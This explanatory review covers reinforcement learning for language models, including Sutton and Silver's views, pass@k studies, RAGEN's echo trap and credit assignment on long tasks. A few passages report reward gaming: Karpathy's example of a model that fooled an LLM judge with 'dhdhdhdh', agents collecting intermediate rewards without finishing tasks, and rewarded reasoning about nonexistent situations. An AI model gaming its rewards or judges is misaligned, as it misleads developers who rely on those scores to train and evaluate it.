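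By 2026 he was making this concession more warmly. Asked on the Sequoia podcast whether AlphaZero had surprised him, he said that it made him feel vindicated but could have gone either way, since prior knowledge can help. He said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice they have been enemies. He now describes the skillful use of language as perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He also expects future robots to start with knowledge copied from earlier robots, which would make training on the internet unnecessary. He therefore accepts giving agents prior knowledge, but he objects to getting it from internet text and to the fact that most language models' weights stop changing after training.

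### A world always bigger than the agent

Sutton and Javed base their view that learning can't stop on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents, and two equally large minds can't hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore works with rough approximations, and the best it can do is fit them to the part of the world it is in and refit them when it moves on.

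Continued learning can help an agent even if the world doesn't change. Suppose a building has 1,000 chests, each of which opens with a different trick, and an agent can remember only ten tricks. The agent works in one wing at a time, where it tries to open each of ten chests 20 times before moving on. If it stopped learning before it was deployed, its ten tricks work on 1% of the chests. If it keeps learning and needs one failed attempt to work out each trick, it succeeds 95% of the time, even though it forgets each wing's tricks when it leaves.

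In a seminar summarised by the Alberta institute Amii (2023), Javed presented an early, more modest version of the hypothesis, which covered "many problems" where the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. This version left open whether a much larger agent might avoid the limits of its capacity. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) rules this out in a formal setting where the agent is a program running inside the computer that simulates its world. Such an agent is limited whatever its capacity, and the paper proves that it is equivalent to an agent in a partially observable environment with infinitely many states.

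Patel's example of a new employee shows why this matters in practice. She becomes useful by learning what her clients like and how her company works, which no training program could have taught her beforehand. Sutton took this as support for his view, and it is a good example. But the hypothesis implies only that an agent must keep learning something. It doesn't rule out starting from text, and for building chests, a notebook with ten entries would be enough.

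Sutton wants the learning to go into the weights. Javed accepts that some of it can stay in the context but thinks the weights have to change as well. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and learn, over two or three years, to walk again by watching their feet. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is more permissive than Sutton or Javed is now. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton count adapting in context to feedback from the environment as a form of reinforcement learning.

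Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data and simulators built by engineers. Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulators and to fix them whenever they were wrong. He would rather have an agent learn its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct the errors itself. He agrees that simulation has value, and his objection is about cost and scale.

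Javed doesn't object to pretraining, saying, "We can do as much pre-training as we want." He says the big disagreement is over models that don't learn afterwards. But he doubts that anyone could simply switch learning back on in an existing language model. The algorithms he has in mind learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so a developer would have to use them to train a new foundation model from the beginning.

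### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Three of the cofounders who joined later had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Sequoia, one of the investors, describes the planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that will use no pre-training or imitation and will discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience.

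Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company, is much smaller. They left Keen Technologies, another firm pursuing RL, because they consider current deep learning methods too weak to build on. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that the lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's hardware, since just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts now, which he and Javed would still have to build, would need 20 then.

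Neither company seems to have published results by early October 2026. Sutton said the lab hoped to produce a new generation of continual deep learning "in the next couple years". Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones at first, and says this is why large laboratories, tied to their products, won't pursue them. He may well be right, but then poor early results wouldn't count against the idea, and outsiders will have to wait some time for a fair test. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still expect much more progress from language models.

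Silver and Sutton wrote their manifesto together, but their companies are taking different approaches. Ineffable rules out pretraining, while Sutton and Javed object mainly to stopping after pretraining. Ineffable has also chosen Google Cloud to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. These chips use far more power than 20 watts.

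Silver and Sutton disagree most deeply about where the experience should come from. Sequoia writes that Silver's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and Ineffable has advertised for engineers to work on "Simulated Universes". Sutton says that any simulation of the world is microscopic compared with the real thing. Silver's approach also has to cross the gap between simulation and reality, which he and Sutton said had stopped earlier RL agents. If Ineffable succeeds with worlds its engineers built, that will be evidence against both Sutton's view of simulators and the need for text.

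## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Some critics, unlike Sutton, accept starting from a pretrained model but question how much reinforcement learning (RL) adds to it. In their view, rewards only make a language model more likely to do what pretraining already taught it. If they are right, language-model agents and RL agents still share a training method, because rewards do change the language model's weights, but the convergence is superficial. AlphaZero started with random moves and learned to play Go at a superhuman level, while a language agent would end up with roughly the abilities it had after pretraining.

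Some of these critics compare the problems a model can solve before and after RL when given many attempts at each. Others analyze the training objective algebraically.

### Many tries instead of one

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. A base model, which has only been pretrained, solves each with probability 0.1 on each attempt. After RL, it solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B.

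| Tries per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

RL has more than quadrupled the model's score on a single try, but the model can no longer solve a problem that it could solve before. A benchmark that allows one try per problem shows the higher score but not this loss.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models that other groups had trained with RL. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and allowed up to 1,024 tries per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first try, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then solved more. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9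 percentage points at 128 tries. Coding and visual problems showed the same pattern.

On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one batch of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved all but one of them.

Yue and colleagues also did some training of their own, using GRPO on 2,000 competition-style problems. They tested the model on 821 others.

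| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit came in the first 150 training steps. The next 300 raised the single-try score by 3 percentage points but lowered the score at 256 tries by more than 4. The claim that base models consistently outperform RL-trained models when given many tries is a little too strong, though, because three of the six RL algorithms compared (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1% at 256 tries.

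A model given enough tries can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on questions it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions from a grade-school set and 5 of 6 from AIME24. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, since a program seldom passes a full set of tests by accident.

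Their strongest claim, that every line of reasoning in the RL-trained model already existed in the base model, is less well supported. They found that the base model assigned quite high probabilities to the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked only 16 answers to each of two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of tries. This suggests that imitation is the better way to add abilities, at least while a stronger teacher exists. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) also found imitation very effective for smaller models, but concluded that surpassing the teacher takes large-scale RL.

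### Reinforcement learning in name only?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They point out that when reasoning models are trained in the usual way, nothing arrives from outside while the model writes, and every token gets an equal share of the credit for the final reward. The whole answer therefore counts as a single action. RL researchers call this a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision and no later consequences.

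They then simplify GRPO, leaving out its clipping and the optional penalty for moving away from the original model. What remains is

update = Σᵢ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(attempt i)

apart from a division by each attempt's length. Here A is the group-based advantage, which was +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure in the calendar example. This is close to an older method, filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, in which a model generates attempts, a verifier sorts them and the model learns to imitate the successes. Samineni and colleagues add the failures with the opposite sign, so that every success counts +1 and every failure −1. Their version then differs from simplified GRPO only in the weights.

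They tested the idea on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Imitate successes only | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Avoid failures only | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, with equal weights | 76.4% | 65.9% |

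On GSM8K the methods perform almost equally well. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO and the equal-weight version finished within 1.3 points of each other. On Countdown, however, training on filtered successes finished 18 points behind GRPO. The failures therefore matter too, although people sometimes summarize the paper as showing that RL amounts to training on successes alone.

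Samineni and colleagues also offer an explanation for why reasoning models write more as training goes on. This form of GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of one with 100 tokens. In their Countdown runs, mainly the wrong answers grew longer. Longer answers therefore aren't good evidence that a model has learned to think harder.

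A model that generates new attempts, gets feedback on which ones worked, and is trained to produce more like those is learning by trial and error. This meets even Byrnes's narrow definition of reinforcement learning, because the model isn't given the right answer for each output. The result shows that a very simple kind of RL is enough for these tasks. The algebra doesn't imply that RL adds nothing new, since whether the model discovers anything depends on what turns up among its attempts.

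### What exploration contributes

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result and interpret it more favorably. They treat planning as finding a route through a network of one-way links. A small language model receives a start and a destination and writes the stops in between. When the reward is 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one, with no other penalty, each step of policy-gradient training is identical to imitating the valid routes the model has just produced.

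Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation, which trains on a fixed set of routes, learns only frequencies. For a given destination and current stop, the model reproduces how often each next stop followed in the data. Suppose the data include routes from A to B and from B to C, but no route to C that passes through A. A person would join the two routes, but the imitating model has no frequencies to reproduce when it is at A and going to C, so the theory doesn't determine what it does there. A model that explores can find the joined route by chance, and that route then becomes part of its training data.

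The experiments used a network of 100 stops, with about a fifth of the reachable pairs of stops used for training. Training the model further to imitate the same data made it worse on unseen pairs, while policy-gradient training made it better.

But the RL-trained model also lost variety, and after long enough training it produced only one route for each pair. By then, further training was lowering its accuracy on unseen pairs. For example, if two equally good routes each start at 50%, a batch of eight might by chance contain five of one and three of the other. All eight earn full reward, so the more common route is reinforced more and becomes likelier in the next batch, and nothing restores the balance. This could explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, if the approaches a model drops on easy problems are sometimes the ones that harder problems need.

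A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. In this theory, training with the penalty settles at

q ∝ q_base × exp(p/λ)

for each next stop that keeps any probability at all. Here q is the stop's probability after training, q_base its probability before, p the probability that it leads to a valid route, and λ the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.2, a stop that always works can gain a factor of at most e⁵, about 148, over one that never does. If the odds against the good stop were a million to one, they are still nearly 7,000 to one after training. The penalty preserves variety, but it also ties the trained model to the base model's opinions, much as the critics describe.

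Wang and colleagues had more success with Q-learning, the method used in programs that mastered Atari games. It estimates the value of each possible step, which GRPO doesn't do. Q-learning kept several good routes per pair and did significantly better than policy gradients on unseen pairs when it was rewarded for arriving and penalized for every nonexistent link it used. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero when it was rewarded only for a complete valid route, so it needs a checker that can tell which links exist. The evidence also comes from a single-layer network, far simpler than any model in use.

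### When training widens what a model can do

If the critics are right, RL should raise a model's score when it gets one try at a problem, but not much when it gets many. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that whether this happens depends on the training before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with RL alone, imitation of worked solutions alone, or imitation followed by RL, the standard order.

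After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone raised the single-try score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised the 32-try score. When RL followed imitation, the single-try score rose but the 32-try score fell. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this narrowing comes from the imitation stage and is not inherent in RL.

These results call for caution. RL on the earliest copies sometimes failed altogether, and *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a post on an earlier version of the work, says the team ran it with four random seeds and reported the best result. On harder competition problems, RL alone gained only 5 to 10 points and did not catch up with imitation until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining. A model four times as large gained no more from RL than the small one. Even here, what RL could achieve depended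 heavily on pretraining.

The result also conflicts with that of Yue and colleagues, who found narrowing in mathematics even though their models had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Part of the conflict may come from the number of tries, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 per problem. In a variant of the earlier example, the base model solves each of problems A and B on average once in 200 tries, while the RL-trained model still solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. With 32 tries per problem, the base model scores 0.15 and the trained model 0.50, so RL appears to have widened the model's range. With 1,024 tries, the base model scores 0.99 and the trained model still scores 0.50.

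Another reply is that most studies stop training too soon. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) describes RL that ran for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, and reports that the trained model solved some problems on which the base model failed however many tries it had. Yue and colleagues found that more training meant fewer solvable problems, but their 450-step run used only mathematics, so variety may matter as much as length. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also claims that RL enabled its model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The model's accuracy on AIME24 rose from 55% to 62% after its developers let it write longer answers, but a gain in average accuracy is weaker evidence because it fits both views equally well.

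Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides describe real effects, but in models with different starting abilities. In Qu's account, the effect depends on whether the model already sometimes produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the separate steps. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 41725 into 17254 and then 47254. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

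Three small models first learned F and G separately, until they made almost no mistakes on either. None of them could solve any of 150 combined problems, even with 64 tries at each. Qu then gave some copies of the models a few worked examples of combined problems and trained every copy with GRPO. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Worked combinations before RL | One try: before → after RL | 64 tries: before → after RL |
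|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

With no examples, RL had no successes to reinforce, even though the model knew both operations. With 100 examples, RL more than doubled the share of problems the model could solve in 64 tries, so it did much more than favor solutions the model could already find in that many tries. With 300 examples, most of the gain was in reliability, as the critics would predict.

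Another model, Gemma-3-1B, seemed to break the rule. It too had scored zero on the combined test problems, yet after RL it solved 47.6% of them on a single try. Qu went back to the training problems and found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 tries before RL, which was apparently enough for RL to work.

The experiment is small and artificial, but it suggests that whether an ability is "new" or "existing" is a matter of degree. The useful comparison is with what the base model could find in a practical number of attempts, and by that measure RL sometimes adds a lot. With unlimited attempts, a language model could produce any output, because it gives every string of tokens some probability. The same is true of AlphaZero before training, since a random network gives every legal move some chance, so allowing unlimited attempts would imply that no RL agent has ever learned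 anything new.

### Altered rules

Pass@k comparisons test models on the kind of problem they trained for. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the rules after training. In its card game, the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In its navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass commands such as "northeast" and had to use "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

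The team started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some imitation training, then continued with either more imitation or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Test under altered rules | At the start | After more imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
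| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved every score, but its gains were small compared with the losses from imitation training. A model that had learned to answer "northeast" kept giving that answer after the rules changed. RL helped far more when the scenery changed but the rules stayed the same. After the model was trained on routes in New York, RL raised its success rate on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more imitation training lowered it to 11.1%.

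RL doesn't always generalize, however. GLAM's model also learned by RL, but its success rate fell sharply when the researchers replaced its commands with synonyms. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL also depended on initial training by imitation. Without it, the Llama model rambled so much that the verifier could find no answer to reward, but too much imitation did damage that RL couldn't undo.

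*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats the two methods as effectively equivalent because they change the structure of a model's weights in very similar ways. But Chu and colleagues applied both methods to the same checkpoint and got opposite changes in behavior, which suggests the methods aren't equivalent in any sense that matters to a user.

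### Agents that receive new information

Much of the case against RL adding abilities rests on problems that a model works through alone. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce the new experience that their models lacked. The 2026 experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Qu did not test this, since neither gave the model an environment to explore.

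Part of the formal argument no longer applies to an agent. An agent repairing the calendar program reads files and test results that it couldn't have worked out from the prompt, so its state contains more than its own tokens, and its best next command depends on what it reads. GRPO usually still splits credit equally, and the update still makes the commands in successful attempts more probable, but those attempts now include information from the files and tests.

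Suppose a chest opens with a fixed six-digit code that appears in no text. A base model that guesses once per attempt has about a 0.1% chance of opening it in 1,000 attempts. If one attempt in training does succeed and RL reinforces it, the weights will then contain a fact that pretraining couldn't have supplied. If the lock instead clicks at each correct digit, an agent that listens needs at most 60 guesses. The idea of listening for clicks probably came from pretraining, and RL would only make the agent do it reliably.

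On long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Someone who tested single steps would say that RL had merely sharpened the model, and someone who tested whole tasks would say that it could now do something it couldn't do before. (Outcome rewards alone would rarely get such training started, because successes are so rare at first.)

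Experiments with agents support both views. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent on simulated science tasks, it did better with two attempts than any comparison model did with 64. A small improvement in reliability can't easily explain that result, although 64 attempts are far fewer than the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues allowed. NVIDIA's Polar experiment supports the view that RL brings out existing abilities, because training seems mostly to have taught the model to use an unfamiliar scaffold and added little to its skill at repairing software. A cleaner test would compare the base and trained models on the same scaffold, with hundreds of attempts each, in environments that neither had seen.

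*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studies a related weakness, which is that models often fail to act on what they know. It tested small Gemma models on tic-tac-toe and on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. The models often reasoned their way to the right choice and then made a different one, typically sticking with whatever had paid off early. RL on the models' own written reasoning reduced this problem and made them explore more. It largely helped the models use knowledge they already had.

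## Can rewards train agents on long tasks?

Training agents with reinforcement learning (RL) becomes harder as their attempts get longer. Repairing the calendar program might take an agent thirty commands, while a research project takes thousands of steps over weeks.

### Success becomes rare

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 50-step task in 7.7% of attempts (0.95⁵⁰). GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gets no training signal when they all fail. With eight attempts per group, 47% of groups contain at least one success on the 50-step task, but only about one group in 3,600 does on a 200-step task.

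| Steps in the task | Success rate at 95% per step | Groups of eight with a success | Success rate at 99% per step | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99.9% | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 0.03% | 13% | 68% |

On the 200-step task, raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% makes groups with at least one success more than 2,000 times as common. Developers therefore have a strong reason to raise reliability by imitation before they start RL.

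In most work, an agent can often notice an error and undo it, so it is too harsh to assume that every mistake is fatal. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes the 200-step task 37% of the time. On long tasks, learning to recover from errors may matter more than learning to avoid them.

### One bit per attempt

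Even when successes do occur, a pass-or-fail result carries little information. If the agent succeeds with probability p, one result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, the most it can be, 0.39 bits when p is 7.7%, and about 0.0006 bits at the 200-step success rate in the table.

*Bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares learning from rewards with pretraining. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 100,000, seeing that token in a text gives it 16.6 bits of information. Guessing the token and learning only whether the guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits on average. The two methods provide comparable amounts of information only when the model already succeeds fairly often.

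Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, also counts the computation needed to produce each attempt. In AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. DeepSeek's R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens for a hard mathematics problem, so RL on such problems provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an agent writes around a million tokens per attempt. RL would then provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. He cites the writer Steve Newman's point that an agent trained on projects lasting a month would learn only one bit a month.

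Ord notes that his figures are upper limits and that a model may not learn all the information available from either source. He adds that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. He suggests that RL has still worked so well because it makes models much better at the tasks developers choose, though not at much else. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their developers hadn't expected, and he predicts fewer such surprises from models improved mainly by RL.

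*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, accepts that an attempt yields only one bit, but argues that most of the information in text is irrelevant to the task, whereas this bit is directly about it. The essay uses this to explain why RL often produces large gains within ten training steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. The explanation is plausible because picking the best of 1,000 approaches that a model already knows takes only about 10 bits, while learning English from passes and fails would take vastly more.

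The essay also points out that RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation supplies a target for every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which attempts succeeded. Samineni and colleagues' results on the Countdown puzzle suggest that part of RL's advantage comes from also using the failed attempts.

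On this account, RL can make only small, precise changes to a model, so the model must already be nearly competent. Developers get it there through mid-training, a stage after general pretraining in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks it will later be rewarded for. The essay thus answers Ord on why RL works, but it agrees with *Bits per sample* that a model must already succeed some of the time before RL can teach it much.

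### Which step deserves the credit?

Andrej Karpathy described the third difficulty in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right, RL makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had been good ideas. Karpathy still preferred RL to earlier methods because it can find solutions that no person would have demonstrated.

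The wrong turns do less damage than his description implies, because their effects roughly cancel out over many attempts, but this takes more attempts on longer tasks. In the simplest model, every step adds the same amount of independent noise to the update, so the number of attempts needed to detect one useful step grows in proportion to the length of the task. A 200-step task then needs four times as many attempts as a 50-step task with the same success rate. Each attempt is also four times as long, so the total work is 16 times as much.

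A learned critic, the second network that PPO trains alongside the policy, can divide the credit more finely. It estimates the chance of success after each step, and the change in that estimate measures what the step contributed:

Aₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic gives the calendar repair a 20% chance of success at the start and a 50% chance once the agent has opened the right file. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, opening the file gets +0.3. A pointless command that leaves the chance at 50% gets 0. If the agent then deletes a file it needs and the estimate falls to 10%, that command gets −0.4, even if the repair eventually succeeds. These scores depend on accurate estimates, which the critic has to learn from the same scarce results.

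Process rewards score intermediate steps. If a developer can check the work after every 50 steps of the 200-step task, 47% of groups will contain an attempt that passes the first check, compared with 0.03% that contain a complete success. Training can start from those partial successes. The checks have to measure real progress, though, since an agent may learn to collect intermediate rewards without finishing the task.

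Ordinary programs can't judge half-finished work in most fields, so developers have tried using a language model as the judge. Karpathy thinks this works for perhaps 10 or 20 training steps and then fails, because the agent finds inputs that fool the judge. He described a model that seemed to have become perfect at mathematics. Its solutions began normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored at 100%. Adding that string to the judge's training data would fix that case, but countless other inputs would still fool the judge.

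DeepSeek and Moonshot have since used model-written judgments in large training runs, so his limit of 20 steps doesn't hold for every judge. Their reports don't show that such judges can reliably divide credit among the steps of a long attempt.

### RAGEN and the echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied what goes wrong when small language models learn by RL over several turns. They used four environments:

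- In Bandit, the agent makes one choice between two options with names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer", whose payouts depend partly on chance.
- In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull a box back, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable.
- In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid where a move may not go in the intended direction.
- WebShop is the simulated shopping site from the ReAct experiments.

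The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, or 3 billion for WebShop. Each attempt could last up to five turns and ten actions, far shorter than the tasks that worry Ord and Karpathy. Training was still unstable. On Bandit and Sokoban, scores improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the agent reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later it repeated the same phrases whatever happened. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. The agent learns from its own attempts, so a phrase that happens to accompany reward becomes more common in the next batch and crowds out the alternatives.

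Some warning signs appeared before the collapse. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. After sudden, very large updates to the weights, the model usually did not recover.

The team's remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the tasks where the agent's results vary most. It also uses a critic, drops the penalty for moving away from the original model, and allows larger increases in the probability of good actions. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied results delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented collapse for the whole run. The same filter helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

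The results also give mixed support to Yao's claim that reasoning is what lets a language agent generalize. After training on Bandit, agents that wrote out their reasoning chose correctly 100% of the time on new options, compared with 81% for agents that didn't. On Sokoban, reasoning made little difference (21.5% with it, 20.7% without), and when the researchers changed the puzzle's vocabulary, the agents without reasoning did better, scoring 26% to the others' 19%. The reasoning also shrank during Sokoban training, from an average of 307 tokens to 90. Some attempts earned high rewards even though their reasoning described a situation that didn't exist.

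Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning hardly emerges over several turns unless rewards are fine-grained enough to favor good reasoning. They showed that reasoning faded when rewards depended mainly on the result, but they left most finer-grained rewards to future work, so their proposed solution is still a guess. Model size also matters. Moonshot's K3 learned to take more steps as RL continued, so reasoning does not always fade during training.

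In a follow-up a year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a subtler failure called template collapse. An agent may describe its plan in many different ways and still write much the same thing for every task, such as that it will examine the situation carefully and choose the best move. Researchers often monitor training by measuring the variety of a model's output, and this measure can stay high throughout. The follow-up separates the two kinds of variety:

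H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the task, Z is the reasoning and H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety within a single task, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the task. To estimate I(X; Z), a program picks the task in the batch that best fits each piece of reasoning. If the agent has fully collapsed, the program picks the right task out of 64 about 1.6% of the time, which is chance. This measure fell well before performance did. Across training runs, its correlation with success was modest, at best 0.39, but the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations with success.

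The cause is again that successes are rare. When all attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, the reward has almost no effect on the update. Other terms in the training objective, which keep the model varied and close to its starting point, still affect the update just as strongly, and in the same way for every task. Wang and colleagues tested this by training separate agents on tasks with high, medium and low variation in reward. The agents performed steadily worse as the variation fell.

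They then filtered out tasks with little variation before each update. The table shows the best success rate a 3-billion-parameter model reached during training.

| Training method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | Mathematics with retries | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% | 67.0% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| PPO with the filter | 28.9% | 77.9% | 93.2% | 97.9% |
| GRPO | 12.1% | 70.9% | 91.2% | 95.7% |
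| GRPO with the filter | 21.1% | 67.9% | 92.4% | 97.9% |

Filtering more than doubled PPO's score on Sokoban, but it made almost no difference where the model already did well, and it lowered GRPO's score on Frozen Lake. It also shortened each training step by 26–41% in tests on Sokoban. Without the filter, PPO averaged 67.6% and GRPO 67.5%, so PPO's critic brought no clear overall benefit in tasks of this length.

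### Getting more out of each attempt

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that, at larger scale, critics (value functions) and stored old attempts, both standard in older RL, have generally worked worse for language models than plain GRPO. Critics might become worthwhile on very long tasks, where it matters most to assign credit to individual steps, but the RAGEN experiments are too short to show this. GiGPO is meant to provide some of the same benefit without a critic by computing separate advantages for each turn.

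A curriculum raises the difficulty as the model improves, which keeps the success rate near 50%, where each result is most informative. *Bits per sample* attributes the success of self-play in games to this, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time. The measured gains for language agents are smaller. Xi and colleagues gained 2 to 4 percentage points from staged turn limits, and a large study of mathematics training found that curricula affect a model's learning speed more than its final performance.

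Another idea is to train the agent to predict what its environment will do. Over 200 commands, an agent might read 20,000 tokens of files and error messages. If each token offered one bit of new information, the attempt would provide 20,000 bits, while its final result would provide at most one. Standard RL ignores all of this information because the training program masks tool output. *Bits per sample* similarly observes that someone who founds several companies learns a great deal that doesn't depend on whether each one succeeded.

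A developer could add a separate training objective for predicting tool outputs, or train a world model like the one Silver and Sutton want. Either way, most of those 20,000 bits would be irrelevant to the task because they would concern file names and timestamps. Most of the information in pretraining likewise has little to do with any one task. *Bits per sample* doesn't propose a working method and leaves open what the machine equivalent of such learning would be.

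### The supply of tasks and tests

All of these methods need tasks in large numbers, with an environment to act in and some way to score the result. They also use tasks up as the model masters them, so developers need a continuing supply of harder ones. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, call data a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcast host.)

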